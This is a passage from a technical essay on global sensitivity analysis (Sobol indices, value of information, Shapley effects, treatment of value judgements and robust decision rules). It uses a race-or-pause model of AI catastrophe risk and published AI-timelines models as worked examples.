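In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) explain the first-order index with a scatterplot. The modeller plots the results against one input, cuts that input's range into narrow bins and averages the results in each bin. If the averages differ greatly, the input has a large first-order index. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input. If this index is zero, the modeller can fix the input at any value in its range without changing the results.

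When the inputs are independent, the first-order shares and all the interactions add up to 100%. A model with four inputs has 15 such terms and a model with ten has 1,023, so modellers usually report just two indices for each input.

The race-or-pause example has exact answers if p and r have no cap. For a lognormal input, the variance divided by the squared mean is c² = exp(σ²) − 1, which is 2.35 for p, 0.43 for r and 0.09 for W. The mean benefit of a pause is 2.48 years of consumption, so:

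variance of the benefit = 2.48² × [(1 + c²ₚ)(1 + c²ᵣ)(1 + c²_W) − 1] = 26.1

The variance of k adds 1.5, for a total of 27.6. The first-order share of p is 2.48² × 2.35 / 27.6, or 52%. Multiplying that share by (1 + c²ᵣ)(1 + c²_W) gives the total share of p, 82%.

| Input | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| p, probability of catastrophe | 52% | 82% |
| r, share of risk removed | 10% | 35% |
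| W, worth of remaining life | 2% | 10% |
| k, cost of the pause | 5% | 5% |
| Interactions | 31% | |

The interaction between p and r accounts for 23 of the 31 percentage points. The total shares add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input in it. The cost k has no interactions, since the formula only subtracts it. Capping p and r at 1 changes each of these shares by less than 2 points.

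### Estimating the indices by simulation

Most models have no exact answer, so modellers estimate the indices from two tables of random draws:

1. Draw two independent tables, A and B, with N rows each. Every row is a full set of inputs.
2. For each input, make a mixed table by copying A and replacing that input's column with the one from B.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the mixed tables.
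4. For the first-order index, multiply the result from B by the mixed result minus the result from A. Average this over the rows and divide by the variance of the results.
5. For the total index, square the difference between the result from A and the mixed result, and halve it. Average this over the rows and divide by the variance.

Suppose the first row of A has the central values, which give a net gain of −0.92, and the first row of B has a p of 9%. The first row of the mixed table for p then combines that 9% with the central values of r, W and k, which gives a net gain of +1.24. Only p differs from the row of A, so p caused the whole difference of 2.16, and this row contributes 2.16²/2, or 2.33, to the average in step 5. Step 4 instead compares each row of B with the matching mixed row. The two rows have only p in common, so if their results tend to rise and fall together, p must be the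 reason.

The method takes N × (number of inputs + 2) runs, according to *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022). The example has four inputs, so it needs 6N runs, and a model with ten inputs needs 12N. Estimating the interaction between each pair of inputs as well takes 2N × (number of inputs + 1) runs, according to *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019), a climate-economy study.

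The formula in step 5 comes from the statistician Jansen and is unrelated to the Jensen gap. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) describes it as current best practice. According to *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), N can be a few thousand. The uncapped example needs a much larger N because rare draws dominate its variance. Even with 10,000 rows, the standard error of the step 5 average for p is about 27% of that average. Dividing by the variance cancels part of this error, but a modeller should still repeat the calculation with new draws before trusting the shares.

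### Why variance is a poor guide to decisions

If every pause cost an extra 10 years of consumption per person, the Sobol indices would not change, because adding a constant to k does not affect the variance. But racing would be better in almost every draw, so learning r, W or k would be worth almost nothing.

Variance also weights extreme results heavily. The 1% of draws with the largest benefits account for about two thirds of the variance of the benefit. A pause is clearly better in those draws, whether it gains 30 years of consumption or 60. An input may therefore account for a large share of the variance mostly because of draws where the right policy isn't in doubt.

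Puy and colleagues note the known limitation that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the results are highly skewed or have several peaks.

### The value of information

The value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning the true values before choosing a policy. If G is the net gain from pausing, and racing counts as zero:

value of learning every input = E[max(G, 0)] − max(E[G], 0)

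value of learning x alone = E[max(E[G | x], 0)] − max(E[G], 0)

In the uncapped example, a decision-maker with no further information pauses and expects to gain 0.21 years. One who knew all four inputs would pause only in the 33% of draws that favour it, and would expect to gain 1.32 years. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.11 years per person, or about $62,000 at Jones's 2025 consumption figure. All of this value comes from avoiding the losses that pausing causes in the other 67% of draws.

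To value p alone, the modeller keeps the other inputs at their means, which is valid here because they are independent and the formula is linear in each of them. A pause is then worthwhile if p is above 5.0%. This threshold is slightly lower than the switching value of 5.6%, which is based on central values instead of means.

| Input learned | Choose race if it is | Chance of this | Average gain from the switch | Value of learning it |
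|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | below 5.0% | 68% | 1.3 years | 0.89 years |
| r | below 22% | 56% | 0.8 years | 0.46 years |
| k | above 2.5 years | 33% | 1.1 years | 0.37 years |
| W | below 172 years | 44% | 0.4 years | 0.19 years |

In a model without this shortcut, the modeller picks a value of p at random, runs the model on many draws of the other inputs, and records the average result of the better policy. Repeating this for many values of p and averaging gives the first term of the formula.

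The four values add up to 1.91 years, more than the 1.11 for learning everything, because information about one input can make information about another redundant. Learning r is worth 0.46 years on its own but only 0.12 to someone who already knows p. Learning both p and r provides about 91% of the value of perfect information.

Perfect information about p means learning that the risk is, say, 12%, not whether the catastrophe will happen. No study could measure p exactly, but weaker evidence is also valuable when the decision is this close. Research that removed half the variance of the logarithm of p would be worth 0.62 years, and removing 5% would be worth 0.14 years. These figures assume that the evidence arrives before the choice and that waiting for it causes no loss.

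They also leave out the cost and feasibility of the research. If evidence about p is as hard to obtain as the 2023 adversarial collaboration suggests, studying how well pauses work might be a better investment, even though r ranks second.

### Why the rankings differ

| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Tornado chart | p, k, r, W |
| Total share of variance | p, r, W, k |
| Value of information | p, r, k, W |

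The tornado chart ranks k above r because it holds p at its median of 3%, where even a large change in r has little effect. If the chart held the other inputs at their means instead (5.5% for p), the bar for r would grow from 2.5 years to 4.8, and the bar for k would stay at 3.7. The ranking would then match the one based on value of information.

W ranks above k by total variance because W multiplies p and r. W accounts for 10 percentage points of the variance, but about 8 of those come from interactions, mainly in draws where p × r is already high and a pause is better anyway. The cost k accounts for less of the variance but has the same effect in every draw, including those where the two policies are close. A modeller who used total variance to decide which input to stop studying would drop k, although learning k is worth about twice as much as learning W.

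The first-order shares rank the inputs in the same order as the value of information. Both depend on how far one input moves the expected net gain when the others remain unknown, but only the value of information depends on whether the expected gain crosses zero. If the pause reduced the net gain by another 10 years, the first-order shares would not change, but the value of learning p would fall from 0.89 years to 0.18 and the value of learning r to less than 0.01.

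### How the ranking depends on the ranges

A wider range gives an input a larger share of the variance. If the modeller keeps the median of p at 3% but halves its log standard deviation to 0.55, the middle 90% of draws runs from 1.2% to 7.4% instead of 0.5% to 18%. The total shares become 37% for r, 34% for k, 32% for p and 11% for W, so p falls from first place to third.

Hart and Gremaud point out in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) that the indices are only as useful as they are robust to the choice of distributions. Their related paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), cites earlier work in which different input distributions changed the order of the indices. When the range of an input is disputed, as it is for p, it is worth calculating the indices under several ranges.

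### How it depends on the result that the modeller measures

Besides the net gain in years, the output can be the logarithm of the benefit-cost ratio, ln(p × r × W / k). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which removes all the interactions between inputs. Each input's share of the variance is then its squared log standard deviation divided by 1.91, the sum of the four squares. The output can also be the better policy, coded as 1 for draws in which a pause is better and 0 for draws in which racing is better.

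| Total share of variance | p | r | k | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain in years | 82% | 35% | 5% | 10% |
| Log of the benefit-cost ratio | 63% | 19% | 13% | 5% |
| Policy chosen | 77% | 41% | 34% | 20% |

The share of k rises from 5% to 34% when the output is the policy, because a change in k can change which policy is best in draws where the options are nearly tied, even when it adds little to the spread of the gains. The last row counts every change of policy equally, whether it saves a week of consumption or ten years, while the value of information weights each change by how much consumption it saves.

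*New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast* (2013) points out that Sobol indices relate to one feature of the results. It proposes first choosing a feature of interest, such as a probability or a percentile, and then building an index for it. Someone who fears a very costly mistake may rank the inputs differently from someone who cares only about the average.

### Correlated inputs and heavy tails

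When inputs are correlated, the variance in a model's output no longer divides uniquely into a share for each input. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that modellers can still compute Sobol indices, but can no longer clearly tell from them which inputs the variation comes from.

Shapley effects avoid this problem with a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The modeller imagines learning the inputs one after another and records how much each one adds to the explained variance. An input's Shapley effect is the average of this addition over every possible order. It is never negative, and the effects of all the inputs add up to 100%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) describes them as giving each input its share of what a group of inputs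 contributes together, through correlation or interaction.

The log of the benefit-cost ratio is a convenient test because it has no interactions that could be mistaken for effects of correlation. In the table, only the logarithms of p and r are correlated.

| Correlation | First-order share of p and r | Total share of p and r | Shapley effect of p and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 51% and 0.2% | 73% and 22% | 62% and 11% |
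| 0 | 63% and 19% | 63% and 19% | 63% and 19% |
| +0.5 | 76% and 51% | 35% and 11% | 56% and 31% |

When the correlation is −0.5, a high r usually comes with a low p, and the two effects almost cancel. Judged by its first-order share, r appears to hardly matter, but its total share is 22%. When the correlation is +0.5, the first-order shares of all four inputs add up to 141%, because the contribution that p and r have in common is counted for both. The Shapley effects divide that contribution between them.

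A drawback of this fairness is that an input that is not in the equations can have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that is. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each new input. Iooss reduces the computation by replacing a slow model with a fast statistical approximation.

For heavy-tailed results, a density-based measure compares the whole distribution of results before and after the modeller learns an input. One example is Borgonovo's delta:

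delta = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the result, f(y | x) is the density once x is known, and the expectation is over the possible values of x. Delta is 0 if learning x changes nothing, and it cannot exceed 1.

Rescaling the result does not affect delta. In the example, p has a first-order share of 41% for the benefit-cost ratio and 63% for its logarithm, although the two contain the same information. Its delta is the same for both. But delta treats all changes in the distribution alike, whether or not they change the recommendation, so it cannot replace the value of information.

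### Jones's cutoffs as a test case

A brief literature search found no published variance-based analysis of a model that combines AI-driven growth with extinction risk. Jones's 2023 paper makes a small one possible, because it reports the highest acceptable risk for all 12 combinations of three values of relative risk aversion (γ), two growth scenarios and two death rates. The variance shares below treat all 12 combinations as equally likely. They follow from his cutoffs but do not appear in his paper.

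| Input | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| γ (1.01, 2 or 3) | 68% | 82% |
| Death rate (unchanged or halved) | 10% | 12% |
| Growth (10% a year or infinite consumption at once) | 7% | 21% |

Growth has a larger total share than the death rate but a smaller first-order share. Growth matters greatly when γ is close to 1 and hardly at all otherwise, so most of its influence comes from its interaction with γ.

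If the modeller leaves out the rows with γ = 1.01, the death rate accounts for 98% of the variance and γ for 2%. An economist who considers 2 and 3 the only reasonable values of γ should therefore focus on how AI will affect medicine. For an economist who thinks γ might be near 1, γ is the most important input.

Growiec and Prettner find a similar interaction when growth itself raises the hazard. The growth rate affects the acceptable risk much more when γ is 1 or lower.

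### What analyses of AI automation models have found

The closest applied work is on models of how fast AI will automate research or the economy. These models leave out the trade-off between the benefits of AI and the chance of extinction, so their rankings show which inputs most affect automation dates and economic output.

One is GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI. In the model, investment buys effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software), which automates tasks, raises output and pays for further investment. Epoch's documentation names the inputs that matter most in its experience with the model:

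- the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task, with a default of 10^36.5 operations and a range from 10^33 to 10^41
- how long before that point AI starts to automate a growing share of tasks
- the returns to research on hardware and software

If the returns to software research stay above 1, progress accelerates until the model's physical limits slow it down. If they are below 1, progress slows even as investment rises. The default is 1.25, but the estimates Epoch cites range from 0.5 to 5.

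Epoch's list comes from experience, and the documentation says a formal sensitivity analysis is planned. That analysis would take a lot of computing, because GATE has about 35 parameters and the two-table method with 1,000 rows would need about 37,000 runs. In each run, a computer searches for the best path of investment and, in *GATE* (2025), the best way to divide compute between training AI and running it. Epoch warns that the search becomes unreliable for some parameter values, so errors in the search could make an input look more important than it is.

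Epoch AI had earlier published a simulation of another model, the Full Takeoff Model. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes reports with 10,000 samples of the inputs and an analysis of which parameters matter. Epoch calls this analysis superficial.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when AI will fully automate coding. The model relies on AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) reports a test by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers. With his inputs, full automation arrives in 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. If the horizon instead grows exponentially, the date moves to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon also doubles about every four months, as it had recently. How much the growth pattern matters therefore depends on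 the doubling time.

The same post compares the model with the group's previous one, which predicted a similar milestone about five years earlier. New parameter estimates account for about one year of the difference, and lower projections of computing power and staff account for another. The other three years come mainly from changes to the equations, including a correction for diminishing returns to software research. A Sobol analysis of the old model would not have revealed this three-year difference, because it varies only the inputs.

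METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a simpler alternative to the AI Futures model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for its sensitivity to whether doublings get easier, an assumption that could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. This 21-year shift is much larger than the five-year shift in Kokotajlo's test, which compared only two settings.

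In its own analysis, METR fixes one parameter at a time, samples the others, and records the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. This is close to a first-order analysis, but with medians instead of means. The two parameters that delay the date most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate additional tasks. Each has to be near the top of its range to have a large effect, and METR concludes that both would have to be high for the median to fall after 2036. The relative importance of researchers and computing power has little effect on the date, because both grow quickly in the model.

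An input that a modeller fixes has a sensitivity index of zero, however uncertain it is. METR excluded the possibility that doublings get easier, so its analysis cannot rank that assumption, which METR considers the most influential in the AI Futures model.

Even a reliable ranking of inputs by their effect on predicted dates might not apply to the choice between racing and pausing. In the e/acc calculation of deaths with and without a pause, the years before AI arrives cancel out, so learning the arrival date would have no value. In Jones's spending model, however, the best budget depends on when the risk arrives, so learning that date could be valuable.

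## Whether value judgements belong in the simulation

Some inputs, known as normative parameters, express value judgements. In models of AI catastrophe, the main ones are the discount rate, relative risk aversion (γ) and the weight on future people. A probability distribution may be the wrong way to describe doubt about these inputs, but fixing them gives them a sensitivity index of zero, even when their values are disputed.

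Facts and values can mix within a single input. Economists often build the discount rate on money from three parts, using the Ramsey formula:

discount rate = ρ + γ × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is the pure rate of time preference, which measures how much less a person's welfare counts just because it comes later. If ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and consumption grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 5%. If AI raises growth to 10%, the rate rises to 21%. Growth is an uncertain fact, so a modeller can draw it at random, but ρ is a moral judgement. A modeller can also take the discount rate from market interest rates. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *We must discount, but how much?* contrasts this with the prescriptive approach, which sets the rate partly by value judgements. A single distribution for the whole discount rate mixes forecasts of growth with opinions about ethics.

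### The case for keeping values out of the draws

Morgan and Henrion (1990), in *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, accept that people can be unsure about their own preferences but do not think probability is the right way to represent this doubt. *Sources and Types of Uncertainty* (CCSP, 2008), a draft chapter for the US Climate Change Science Program that draws on their work, explains that only empirical quantities, which can in principle be measured, have "a true, as opposed to an appropriate or good value", whereas a decision-maker's own discount rate, risk aversion or value of life is a choice.

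Under a test in *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Morgan 2006), a quantity is well defined if a clairvoyant could state its value. "The retail price of gasoline in 2008" fails until someone specifies the place, the date and the octane rating. The probability of catastrophe in the race-or-pause example depends on an event that passes the test once the modeller defines the catastrophe and sets a deadline. The proper weight on future people fails however much detail the modeller adds, because the clairvoyant would have nothing to look up.

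For such inputs, CCSP recommends parametric analysis, which shows the results for several values of the input, or switchover analysis, which finds the value at which the preferred option changes. It gives the example of setting the value of life at $0.5 million, $1 million, $5 million, $10 million or $50 million. In the race-or-pause example, racing has the higher expected value at the three lowest figures and pausing at the other two.

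Averaging over values also hides which conclusion follows from which ethical view. If a simulation includes people who give future generations no weight and people who give them a great deal, its mean net gain describes neither group's view, and a reader in either group cannot recover the answer for that group. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* notes that people who hold other ethical frameworks may not accept rankings from cost-benefit analysis at all. In slides for IRGC's *CRAG Symposium* (2018), Morgan lists separating values from facts as one benefit of an explicit uncertainty analysis, but a simulation that draws both at random loses that benefit.

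Morgan applies similar reasoning to experts who disagree about facts. He and his colleagues asked nine atmospheric scientists how sulphur pollution from a coal plant spreads, and seven health experts how much harm it does. Five of the health experts gave probabilities. Instead of pooling the answers, the team ran each scientist's air model with each health expert's estimates. The separate results showed that disagreement about health effects mattered far more than disagreement about the atmosphere, although the atmosphere had received much of the attention. A pooled estimate of deaths alone would not have shown this.

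### The case for drawing them

Not everyone accepts that values have no true value to be uncertain about. Many philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers, and that a person can be 70% confident in one of them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that such a person should often treat moral doubt like factual doubt. For each option, the person multiplies its value on each moral view by their confidence in that view, and adds up the results:

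expected choiceworthiness of A = sum of (confidence in view i × value of A on view i)

This method accounts for both the probability and the stakes, so someone who thinks future people probably don't matter, but isn't sure, still has some reason to protect them.

A moral view that a planner considers unlikely can also decide the recommendation if it makes the stakes large enough. Suppose a second moral view counts a trillion future people, about 125 times the current population, and values each future life at twice an average person's remaining life. In the race-or-pause example, the benefit of a pause at the central values is then 251 times as large, and the net gain is +269 years of consumption instead of −0.92. A planner who is 99% confident that only present people count, and 1% confident in the second view, gets an expected gain of +1.8. Confidence of 0.34% in the second view is enough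 to change the recommendation. A supporter would say that small probabilities of very large losses should have this effect, while a critic would object that it lets whoever proposes the largest future decide the policy.

Another argument for drawing values from a distribution is that people disagree about them. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The experts disagreed about the discount rate and how to derive it, and most did not follow the simple Ramsey formula. But more than three quarters found the median recommendation, 2% a year, acceptable. A histogram of their answers would be a convenient distribution for a simulation.

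However, it would not represent one person's uncertainty, because some of the spread comes from different forecasts and some from different ethics. Most experts' willingness to accept 2% suggests that people with different ideals may agree on a compromise. A modeller can use that rate as a central setting without assigning it a probability of being true.

According to Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting*, economists had hardly ever treated the discount rate as uncertain before Weitzman's work on the distant future. When they do average over possible rates, the result depends on the shape of the distribution. Freeman and Groom (2013), in *How certain are we about the certainty-equivalent long term social discount rate?*, calculated the size of this effect. Even when they assumed that experts agreed on the distribution's range, mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (how heavy its tails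 are), the possible averages beyond 75 years covered a wide range. Experts would have to agree on the distribution in great detail to get a single average.

γ is the strongest candidate for a random draw because behaviour provides evidence about it. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) estimated γ from 33 studies of how people's working hours respond to pay and income. The average estimate was about 1, and values above 2 were hard to reconcile with any of the studies. Climate economists also often treat γ as an unknown fact. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) lists risk aversion and the discount rate among parameters whose true values are fixed but unknown.

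Morgan and Henrion's rule allows for part of this. When an analyst predicts how other people will behave, those people's discount rates and risk aversion are facts about them, so CCSP accepts a probability distribution. The same distinction applies to W, the worth of a person's remaining life, which the race-or-pause example draws at random. W is a measurement with an error if a government intends to respect what people would pay for their own safety, but a value judgement if the government is deciding how much it ought to spend to save a life.

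Even a perfect measurement of γ would leave a moral question, because models of AI also use γ to weigh a richer future against the risk of extinction. Using an estimate from labour-supply studies for that purpose is an ethical choice, although a natural one.

### Why the choice of units can decide the answer

Anyone who draws γ at random and averages utility also faces a technical obstacle. When γ is above 1, the size of the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) in the utility formula depends on the unit for consumption, c. Suppose consumption rises tenfold:

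| Consumption rises from | Gain in utility, γ = 1 | Gain in utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.30 | 0.495 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.0000495 |

The two rows can describe the same event, with consumption measured in units 100 times smaller in the lower row. The logarithmic gain stays the same, while the gain at γ = 3 falls by a factor of 10,000. In general, making the unit s times smaller multiplies differences in utility by s^(1−γ).

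Multiplying every option's utility by a positive factor that depends on γ doesn't change the options' ranking in a model with a single γ. But when a simulation averages across values of γ, it gives some of those values more weight than others.

Jones's 2023 model shows how large the effect can be. With 10% growth and no change in the death rate, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 36% when γ is 1 and 1.9% when γ is 3. Suppose a planner gives these two values of γ equal probability, averages welfare across them and then calculates the cutoff. The table uses Jones's later figure of $56,000 for average consumption, and in every row a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

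| Unit of consumption | Consumption today | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 56,000 | 36% |
| Years of today's consumption | 1 | 24% |
| Millions of dollars | 0.056 | 2.1% |

With a 10% risk of extinction, the planner would adopt AI if the spreadsheet were in dollars and reject it if the spreadsheet were in millions of dollars. More simulation draws would not remove this difference, because each row is the exact average for its unit.

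### Ways to put different views on one scale

The planner can avoid this arbitrary result by normalising the views, which means putting them on a common scale. Every method of normalisation assumes that something is equally important on all the views.

One method assumes that an extra dollar for an average person today matters equally under each view. The modeller divides each view's utility by the marginal utility of today's consumption, which expresses it in years of current consumption, the unit used in the race-or-pause example. This gives the 24% cutoff in the middle row. The result depends on whose dollar is used, and the planner could just as well choose a person ten times richer. An extra dollar for that person adds 1/10 of a unit of utility when γ is 1 and 1/1,000 when γ is 3, so making the two equal multiplies the weight of the γ = 3 view by 100 and lowers the cutoff to 2.5%.

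Another approach sets a common scale using the options' values under each view instead of dollars. *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (Lockhart, 2000) proposes giving every view the same difference in value between its best and worst options. *Moral Uncertainty* favors giving every view the same variance across the options, so that the scale depends on all of them. Both methods assume that each view should have equal influence, however high the stakes are under that view.

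When there are only two options, both methods amount to a vote weighted by the planner's confidence in each view. In the Jones example, the two values of γ lead to different choices for any risk between 1.9% and 36%. The planner is equally confident in both values, so the vote is tied throughout that range and the planner would get no advice.

With more options, an option that nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose the planner is 60% confident in a view that puts racing 1 unit above pausing, and 40% confident in a second that puts pausing 10 units above racing. If both views are scaled to equal ranges, racing wins by 60 to 40. Suppose the planner then also considers a permanent ban on advanced AI, which the first view puts 20 units below racing and the second puts level with racing. The first view's range grows from 1 to 20, so its preference for racing over pausing counts for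 a twentieth as much. Pausing then wins, although the ban is the worst option overall. Scaling to equal variances gives the same reversal.

The planner could also follow the most likely view without comparing the views. This works badly for a continuous parameter like γ, because no exact value has much probability and the most likely view depends on how the modeller groups the values. A group covering values between 1 and 2 might be more likely than any of the narrower groups, but if the modeller splits it in half, each half might be less likely than one of them.

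The choice of normalisation is a value judgement, because facts about the economy can't show which one is right. A simulation that draws values at random therefore contains at least one value judgement beyond those in the table of inputs, and this one is harder to notice.

### What Jones and Bostrom do

Jones mostly follows Morgan and Henrion's rule by fixing γ and the discount factor in his 2025 model of safety spending. He treats concern for future people separately, and remarks that adding them is mathematically easy but raises complicated philosophical issues.

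The value of life is only an apparent exception. Jones draws it from a range of $5 million to $15 million, but his reasons for the limits are mainly factual. The low end is for readers who think existing estimates are too high, and the high end allows for benefits from AI such as longer lives.

Fixing γ affects the spending model much less than it would affect the 2023 model. Jones sets the value of life directly in years of consumption, so γ determines only how painful it is to give up more consumption as safety spending rises. In the units of his draft, the best level of spending at the central values is 18% of GDP when γ is 1, 16% when it is 2 and 14% when it is 3. γ does not affect the point at which any spending becomes worthwhile. CCSP advises that a value may need no further refinement if the policy is the same across the range of interest. By that standard, the weight on future people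 deserves more attention than γ, because even limited altruism nearly doubles the recommended spending in the same units.

Bostrom presents most of his value judgements in tables. He starts without discounting, then adds a 3% discount rate, then assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally assumes each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. A reader who rejects one of these assumptions can look at a different table. He leaves the interests of people who might exist in the future to later work instead of giving them a random weight.

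One of his models also draws a fact at random while holding the values fixed. The planner doesn't know how dangerous a newly built system is, and gives equal probability to seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%. Safety tests then provide evidence about the true level. The discount rate and the value of extra years stay at their medium settings.

Drawing the risk-aversion parameter γ from a general-purpose distribution risks giving a model a value meant for a different quantity. Bostrom uses 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics, while Jones uses 2. These values are compatible because Bostrom's applies to years of life and Jones's to consumption. In Bostrom's simplest model, a γ of 0.26 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. Using 2 in the same formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk of it would be acceptable.

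Even a complete set of tables would not give one answer for everybody. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours launching sooner. This weight is another normative parameter, and most models set it implicitly.

### Simulating the facts within each set of values

A workable compromise is to draw the facts at random and vary the values openly:

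1. Sort the inputs into facts and value judgements, and split any input that contains both.
2. Choose a few settings for each value judgement, including ones that critics of the model would choose.
3. Run the simulation for every combination of settings, using the same draws each time.
4. Report the results for each combination, and find the settings at which the recommendation changes.

The number of combinations limits the second step, since three settings for each of four inputs give 81 results. Analytica's *Parametric analysis*, a guide to a modelling program, advises starting with one or two inputs and says that varying more than three or four together rarely helps, mainly because people can't understand the output.

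In the race-or-pause example, k, the cost of the pause, has to be split into lost income and lost lives. Suppose the pause lasts a year and delays a tenfold rise in consumption. With utility measured in years of current consumption, the loss of income is equivalent to 2.3 years when γ is 1, 0.9 when it is 2 and 0.5 when it is 3. During the delay, people also die whom better medicine would have saved. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If AI could prevent four fifths of those deaths and each life is valued at 180 years, this loss is about 1.1 years. With γ at 2, the total is 2 years, as before.

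In the table, these totals are medians, and every other distribution is unchanged. The last two rows use Jones's assumption of modest altruism, which triples the value of avoiding extinction. Gains are in years of consumption per person.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of the pause | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Present people only: mean net gain | −1.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Present people only: draws favouring a pause | 20% | 33% | 39% |
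| Modest altruism: mean net gain | +3.5 | +5.1 | +5.6 |
| Modest altruism: draws favouring a pause | 49% | 64% | 70% |

Racing has the higher expected value when γ is 1 and only present people count. The recommendation changes if γ rises to about 1.8, which is within the range economists commonly use, or if γ stays at 1 and the planner also counts about 2.3 billion future people, each worth twice an average person's remaining life. Two people who disagree about the policy can therefore check whether they disagree about γ, about future people or about the facts behind the table.

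A simulation that gave the three values of γ equal probability and counted only present people would produce a mean of −0.19, which favours a race, although two of the three settings favour a pause. That mean assumes that a dollar given to an average person today has the same value under every setting. If the same assumption were made about a dollar given to someone ten times richer instead, the three settings would have weights of 1, 10 and 100, and the mean would favour a pause.

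The table can still mislead if the modeller chooses the settings badly. Without the column for γ = 1, every mean would favour a pause, and readers might think that the recommendation doesn't depend on values. Choosing whether to decide by expected value or by the share of draws is also a value judgement. Under modest altruism with γ = 1, the two rules lead to different recommendations, because the mean favours a pause but 51% of draws favour a race. CCSP warns that analysts often leave such decision rules unstated and sometimes switch between them within one analysis without noticing.

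## When no distribution can be defended

For some inputs, any distribution looks arbitrary. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk from AI, and the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended at 20% and 0.12% for the risk itself. A modeller in this position can use weaker information, such as a range of values without weights. There are several ways to get from a range to a recommendation:

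- **Bounds:** calculate the lowest and highest results that the range allows, and recommend a policy only if it is better throughout.
- **Worst case:** choose the policy that does best under the inputs that are worst for it.
- **Minimax regret:** choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.
- **Robust decision making:** test policies on many scenarios, find out where each one fails, and redesign them.
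- **Adaptive policies:** choose a first step, and decide how later steps will depend on the evidence.

Bounds on the mean of a parameter are sometimes enough to choose a policy. In the race-or-pause example with independent inputs, pausing is better if the mean of p is above 5.0%. People who disagree about the shape of the distribution may still agree that its mean is below 4%, which favours racing. If they can only say that the mean is between 2% and 10%, the expected net gain from pausing is anywhere from −1.4 to +2.2 years of consumption, and the bounds do not determine which option is better.

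### How the range decides the answer

Extinction is the worst outcome under both policies, so a worst-case rule has to compare their expected results under the worst inputs. If only p is unknown, both policies do worst at the top of its range, so the rule favours a pause if the top is above the switching value of 5.6%.

Regret depends on both ends of the range of p, because racing has its largest regret at the top, where a pause would have gained 36 × p − 2 years, and pausing has its largest at the bottom, where it loses 2 − 36 × p years.

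| Range for p | Largest regret from racing | Largest regret from pausing | Worst case favours | Minimax regret favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | 0 | 2.0 | race | race |
| 0 to 10% | 1.6 | 2.0 | pause | race |
| 0 to 12% | 2.3 | 2.0 | pause | pause |
| 0.12% to 20% | 5.2 | 2.0 | pause | pause |
| 0 to 99.9% | 34 | 2.0 | pause | pause |

The top two rows use the ranges from Jones's spending model, and the range in the last row extends to Yampolskiy's estimate. Raising the upper limit from 10% to 12% changes the minimax-regret answer, although few people could defend one limit over the other.

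In this example, minimax regret favours a pause whenever the midpoint of the range for p is above 5.6%. A modeller who adopts the rule to avoid choosing a distribution therefore gets the same recommendation as from an expected value calculated with a uniform distribution over that range.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. When p, r and k each vary between their 5th and 95th percentiles, with W at 180, the worst case combines a high risk with a pause that causes large losses and hardly works. Under those inputs pausing does 2.1 years worse than racing, so the worst-case rule favours racing. But racing has a maximum regret of 16.8 years, compared with 4.5 for pausing, so minimax regret favours pausing.

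### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator may want a guarantee that holds for every plausible value of an unknown input. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies two such guarantees about AI development, where the unknown input is the productivity of safety research. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of control over AI. The second is a deadline for the leading developer to reach each level of capability, so that a rival cannot overtake it.

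In the model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−S). The lab starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and finishes with one that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. Getting from the first to the second takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more.

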